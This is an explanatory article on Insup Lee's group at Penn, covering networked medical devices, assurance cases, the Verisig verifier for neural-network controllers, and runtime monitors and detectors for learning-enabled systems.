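Another of the team's examples was an X-ray taken during surgery. Staff have to pause the patient's ventilator so that moving lungs don't blur the picture, and patients have died because nobody restarted it. The X-ray machine could pause and restart the ventilator automatically. A safer option is to leave the ventilator running and have it report its state, so that the X-ray machine can take the picture in the short gap between breaths. This makes the timing more demanding, but a software failure would spoil a picture instead of leaving the patient without air.

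Penn and Kansas State University built the Medical Device Coordination Framework, a prototype for such combinations. A clinician chooses an application, and the framework connects the devices it needs and runs the program that coordinates them. King, Arney and colleagues (2010) used the framework to prototype the pump design. In 2012, it still couldn't reserve processor time or network capacity for an application, so other hospital traffic could delay a stop command beyond the half second that the safety calculation allows.

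Regulators approve individual devices, but a hospital could assemble the same system from many combinations of pump and oximeter, and it isn't clear who would count as its manufacturer. Lee and colleagues suggested approving a specification that every combination would have to meet. They also thought companies had a commercial incentive to avoid open connections, since a company can profit from selling a suite of devices that work only with one another.

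The 2012 paper on medical cyber-physical systems discussed these projects together. Its authors included a nurse and a physician from Penn's hospital. The paper argued that engineers should model patients and caregivers as well as devices, and it described a "smart alarm" for patients recovering from heart bypass surgery. Ordinary monitors sound an alarm whenever one reading crosses a limit, and staff who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them. The smart alarm used rules from intensive-care nurses to assess four vital signs together. Lee and colleagues reported that it cut false alarms by 57% without suppressing any true ones.

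Their 2016 account gives reason for caution. The researchers had suitable data for only nine of the 27 patients they observed, covering about 12 and a half hours. They ran the alarm on stored readings, so it never guided care. It flagged nine of the ten occasions when staff intervened. It missed the tenth, probably because the warning sign was a trend in the readings and its rules used only current levels.

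### What reached hospitals and regulators

The FDA published with Lee's group on the pump project and encouraged manufacturers to adapt the models, though its account of the project names no company that did. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)* offers the material for academic research only and leaves manufacturers responsible for validating their own products. The group's pump software and oxygen-sensor design remained research prototypes. In 2016 Lee and colleagues wrote that automatic control across several networked medical devices had not yet entered mainstream practice.

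In May 2017, Penn's engineering and medical schools launched Penn Health-Tech to develop medical devices, with Lee and Brian Litt as co-directors. In August 2020, Lee's team began working with Penn's nursing school and Hillrom, a maker of hospital equipment, on how hospitals could use their devices better.

In July 2021 Lee founded VitalCore Software Inc. through a Penn programme for start-ups. The company shares its name with the centre's system for monitoring networked medical devices. It is the clearest attempt to turn this research into a business, but neither Lee's 2023 CV nor Penn's anniversary article that year mentions a product on sale or regulatory approval.

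The anniversary article also introduced two newer members: Benjamin Lee, a computer architect, and Mingmin Zhao, who uses wireless signals to monitor people without touching them. They were planning a project with Insup Lee on devices that compete for a person's attention, as when a watch and a car issue warnings at the same time. In October 2025, Penn Engineering's news from the centre featured glasses that monitor the wearer's health by tracking blinks.

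The centre now describes much of its work as "Safe AI". Its aims, according to its *PRECISE Industry Day* (2024), include building reliable autonomous systems and finding ways to justify confidence in their behaviour. Its researchers are also studying the limits of what robots can learn.

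## Assurance for systems that learn, and Lee's stated views

Engineers need an assurance case to argue from evidence, such as proofs and monitoring records, that a device is safe enough to use. Lee's group built assurance cases for medical devices, and later had to work out what an assurance case could include when part of the system is a neural network.

### How an assurance case works

An assurance case consists of claims about a system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that the evidence supports the claims, as Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) explain in *I came, I saw, I certified*.

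Eunkyoung Jee, Lee and Sokolsky wrote an assurance case for pacemaker software, which the group had developed in much the same way as its infusion pump. A pacemaker has to send a pulse to the heart if no natural beat comes within a set time. If the main claim were that the software always does this on time, the argument could follow the steps of the engineers' work. They would claim that the model obeys the timing rule, with a proof as evidence, and that the code does what the model does, with tests as evidence. They would also need to claim that the processor runs the code fast enough, which only measurements on the device can support. The argument would be incomplete without this last claim, and the group's first pacemaker code did miss its timing tolerances.

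The case must also state its assumptions. One might be that the pacemaker's lead, the wire to the heart, stays in place. If the lead comes loose, the pacemaker's pulses don't reach the heart, even if every claim about the software is true.

Lee has also worked on how to express the strength of evidence. In January 2016, according to the University of Pennsylvania's list of his publications, Lee, Lian Duan and three others presented a paper on representing confidence with a *beta distribution*. In this use, the distribution is a curve that shows how plausible each value from 0 to 1 is as the probability that a claim holds. For example, if one device passes 9 of 10 independent tests and another passes 90 of 100, both have a 90% pass rate, but the second result is stronger evidence. If every pass rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the beta distribution has a mean of 0.83 and a standard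 deviation of 0.10 for the first device, and a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.03 for the second.

The main objection to assurance cases is that they may rationalise a decision already made. The engineers who write the case usually work for the company that wants to sell the product, so they look for evidence that it is safe and stop when they have enough. For example, in his official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

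Defenders reply that a written argument gives an independent reviewer something specific to attack, which a stack of test reports does not. The authors can also record their own doubts about each step. Sung Une Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each case before approval. (Sung Une Lee works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and is a different person from Insup Lee.)

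These replies are good only if outsiders can see the case and have time to read it. Sivakumar and colleagues mention a 200-page preliminary case for monitoring traffic on airport surfaces. They complain that researchers who write about cases for machine learning often don't publish a complete one. Putting numbers on confidence doesn't remove the bias either, because the same engineers choose which evidence to count.

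### What changes with a neural network

The pacemaker's engineers could check their software against a timing rule. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a stop sign, so a neural network that learns to recognise one has no complete specification.

The network may also behave differently when the data it receives in use differs from its training data, a difference researchers call *distribution shift*. Fog or a new type of camera might cause such a shift. Test results from clear weather are therefore weak evidence of how the network will perform on a drive in fog. Even on familiar data, altering an image very slightly can change the network's answer.

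PRECISE worked on these problems in a project for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, with a team that included Lee, Alur, Pappas, Sokolsky and Weimer. The project's title began "Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches", referring to analysis before a system goes into use and monitoring afterwards. In *Postdoctoral positions in learning-enabled CPS at University of Pennsylvania*, the center sought applicants with experience in fields ranging from machine learning to assurance cases, preferably in more than one.

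### Verisig

The best-known result on the "static" side is probably Verisig, a tool for proving that a vehicle steered by a neural network stays safe. Earlier tools could prove facts about a network's output, but the same steering command can be harmless in the middle of a corridor and cause a crash near a wall. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) therefore analysed the network and the vehicle together.

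Engineers already had tools for analysing hybrid systems. These tools take differential equations as input, so the researchers turned the network into differential equations. Each neuron in the networks they studied computes a weighted sum of its inputs, x, and outputs the *sigmoid* of x, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

To get the same value from a differential equation, they introduced an artificial clock, t, and a quantity g that starts at 0.5 and changes at the rate

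dg/dt = x × g × (1 − g).

When t reaches 1, g is exactly σ(x). If x is 2, for example, g climbs from 0.5 to about 0.88. All the neurons in a layer do this at once. The clock then resets, and the next layer starts with sums calculated from the results. After the last layer, the network's output goes into the vehicle's equations as a command.

An existing tool called Flow\* then calculates a region that contains every state the combined system can reach. If the region contains no crash, the modelled vehicle can't crash. But the region is always somewhat too large, so a crash inside it may be real or may come from the approximation. The error grows with the range of starting positions, so the researchers divided that range into small pieces and checked each separately.

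Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, reported results for four simulated systems.

| System | Property | Length of run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underpowered car on a hill | Reaches the top with a score of at least 90 | Up to 112 steps |
| Quadrotor drone | Stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path | 30 steps |
| Cruise control | Keeps a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 5 seconds |
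| Small racing car | Stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls in a right-angle turn | 7 seconds |

In the car on the hill, a standard machine-learning exercise, a car has to reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed and loses points for using its engine. A network is usually considered to have solved the exercise if it averages 90 points over 100 attempts. Using Verisig, the researchers proved that the car would score at least 90 from every starting point in 12 of 13 intervals. In the last interval they found a starting point from which it scored only 88, which an average over 100 random starts could easily have hidden.

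The 2020 paper also replaced the differential equations with polynomials that have known worst-case errors. This made Verisig about ten times faster, and each piece of the cruise-control problem took about 25 minutes instead of more than nine hours. The paper won the ACM TECS best paper award, according to the PRECISE Center's *PRECISE Team Wins ACM TECS Best Paper Award at ESWeek 2022* (2022).

The racing car is the most informative of the four because the group also drove a real one. It steers by LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest surface along each of many laser rays. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but in *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) found that Verisig could handle about 40, or a network of about 250 neurons with fewer rays. The network took only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the time went to the corridor, because a small uncertainty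 in the car's position can change which wall a ray hits, and the tool has to follow each possibility.

The researchers then tested 12 networks on the real car, with ten runs each. When they covered most of the reflective surfaces in the corridor, 109 of the 120 runs were safe, compared with 76 when the surfaces were uncovered. A reflected LiDAR ray makes it look as if there is no wall in that direction, and the model had no such rays. Verisig had proved seven of the 12 networks safe. In the uncovered corridor, five of these were each safe in nine of ten runs, but the other two crashed in 18 of their 20 combined runs. The proofs were still correct about the model, but an assurance case that cited them would have had to assume that LiDAR readings are accurate, which was false in that corridor.

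Verisig's proofs also cover only short runs. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, has since presented an approach to proofs that cover runs of unlimited length. This addresses the 7-second horizon, but a proof still depends on its model of the world, however long a run it covers.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A proof or a test record may not apply to unfamiliar inputs, so one precaution is to detect those inputs. Yahan Yang, Ramneet Kaur, Souradeep Dutta and Lee won an award in 2022 for a detector that does this. Kaur, Lee and others also built several detectors that use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for controlling how often an alarm is false.

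In the basic method, engineers set aside, say, 99 familiar images and score each for how strange it looks, then score each new image the same way. If a new image looks stranger than all 99, its rank is 1 in 100. A detector that sounds an alarm for ranks of 1 to 5 in 100 will flag at most 5% of familiar images on average. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the network works.

The method assumes that new familiar images are like a random draw from the same source as the 99. Consecutive frames from a car's camera violate this assumption because each looks much like the one before, so the group designed some of its later detectors for sequences. The 5% limit applies only to false alarms. The method can't guarantee how many unfamiliar images the detector catches, because that depends on how good the score is.

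An alarm is also hard to interpret. A proof might show that a car won't hit anything if its camera locates obstacles to within half a metre. If the detector then reports an odd-looking stop sign, the engineer doesn't know whether the proof still applies.

### Combining monitors of a proof's assumptions

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), which Lee co-wrote, connects monitors directly to a system's safety proof. Engineers first prove the system safe under stated assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate, as the system runs, the probability that the assumption holds. They combine these estimates into one confidence figure for the whole proof.

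Each monitor has to be *calibrated*, meaning that when it outputs 0.8, the assumption should hold about 80% of the time. The researchers adjusted each monitor on recorded data to improve its calibration, and could make its estimates more conservative by penalising overconfidence more heavily.

Suppose a proof needs three assumptions, and calibrated monitors give them confidences of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77. They may not be independent, since fog could upset several at once. Even then, the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their failure probabilities, 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.25, so the proof applies with a probability of at least 0.75. That probability also can't exceed 0.9, the lowest of the three confidences, so the average of the three, 0.92, is too high.

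With weaker monitors, dependence matters much more. Three confidences of 0.6 give 0.22 if the assumptions are independent, but the guaranteed minimum is zero.

Ruchkin and colleagues proved limits on the error from multiplying or averaging two confidences, under several simplifying conditions, and left combinations of three or more for later work. They tested the method on the car on the hill and on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. The proof that the vehicle stays in this range assumes that it starts from a position and heading the researchers had verified and moves according to its equations. In about a third of the runs, one of its fins could stick, which broke the assumption about its movement.

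The researchers measured how well each monitor separated safe cases from unsafe ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For the underwater vehicle, the two monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66 separately, and 0.82 when multiplied. For the car, they scored 0.70 and 0.67 separately, and 0.78 together. Combining the monitors clearly helped for the car but made very little difference for the underwater vehicle, where one monitor alone scored almost as high.

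The combined figure is the chance that the proof applies, which can be lower than the chance that the system is safe. In practice the two were close, because when the assumptions failed, the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time and the car 18%. More seriously, the car's monitors remained overconfident in readings above 90%, the ones an operator would most want to rely on, even after the researchers tuned them to be cautious. The researchers suggested using the method as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

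### Lee's views on AI safety

Nearly all of Lee's papers have co-authors, so the opinions in them are not necessarily his alone. His official PRECISE Center biography gives the aim of his research as improving the "correctness, safety, and timeliness of life-critical embedded systems" and includes "safe autonomy" among his newer subjects. The biography doesn't take a position on AI.

In a short paper, *Monitor and Recover*, Vivian Lin and Lee (2025) argue that researchers have put too much effort into detecting unfamiliar inputs so that the network can avoid acting on them. They call this approach "detect and abstain", and one of their examples is a detector from Lee's own group.

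They object that a network can often handle an unfamiliar input well, so many of the alarms are needless, like those of the hospital monitors that staff learn to ignore. They also object that abstaining leaves nobody in control unless a person is ready to take over. The group's painkiller pump could safely stop in uncertain cases, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop steering.

Lin and Lee propose that engineers monitor safety directly. Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. It predicts a vehicle's path and calculates how far the vehicle will be from breaking a safety rule. If the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from obstacles and the predicted distance is 3 metres, the margin is 1 metre. The monitor then puts an error range around the margin. With an error of 0.6 metres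 either way, the vehicle is still safe, but with an error of 1.4 metres it might break the rule, so the monitor sounds an alarm.

The monitor adjusts its error range based on how accurate its recent predictions were. This gives a statistical guarantee under any distribution shift, though for a method of this type the guarantee applies to the long-run average, not to any single prediction. In simulations with fixed and moving obstacles, the monitor caught most violations in time. It needs to be faster before a vehicle could use it on the road.

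The "recover" part of the proposal repairs the input. A program trained by trial and error chooses a series of changes to an image, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, that make it more like the training data. The original network then classifies the result without retraining. In tests with bad weather and corrupted images, this restored part of the lost accuracy.

The case against needless alarms is convincing, and the call for recovery fits what Lee and his co-authors on the MaC project had concluded by 2019. But a safety monitor depends on data about where the obstacles are, and in the racing car's corridor, a monitor using the same LiDAR would also have missed the wall. A detector of strange sensor readings might have flagged that several rays had suddenly returned nothing, so there is still a good reason to have both a monitor and a detector.

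### Larger models

The networks in Verisig's driving tests had at most a few hundred neurons, while large language models, which some engineers now want to put into vehicles and robots, have billions of parameters. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that direct proofs about such models face severe problems of scale, and that it is also hard to specify what to prove. Lee is not an author of the paper, but Ruchkin led the work on combining monitors at Penn before moving to the University of Florida.

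They recommend using a large model to help interpret a scene or suggest a plan, but never to control the machine directly. Engineers would concentrate their proofs on the smaller parts around the model. A monitor would watch the running system and hand control to a simpler, verified controller if necessary, much as in the early MaC experiment.

An assurance case for a large model that isn't part of a physical machine has to rest mostly on tests. Sung Une Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't list all the hazards in advance. There may also be no correct answer to test against, and the best available claim may be that the model is no worse than the system it replaces. The pacemaker's engineers knew that the software they had tested was the software in the patient, but a company that builds a product on someone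 else's model may not know whether it is still using the version it tested, because the supplier can update the model without notice.
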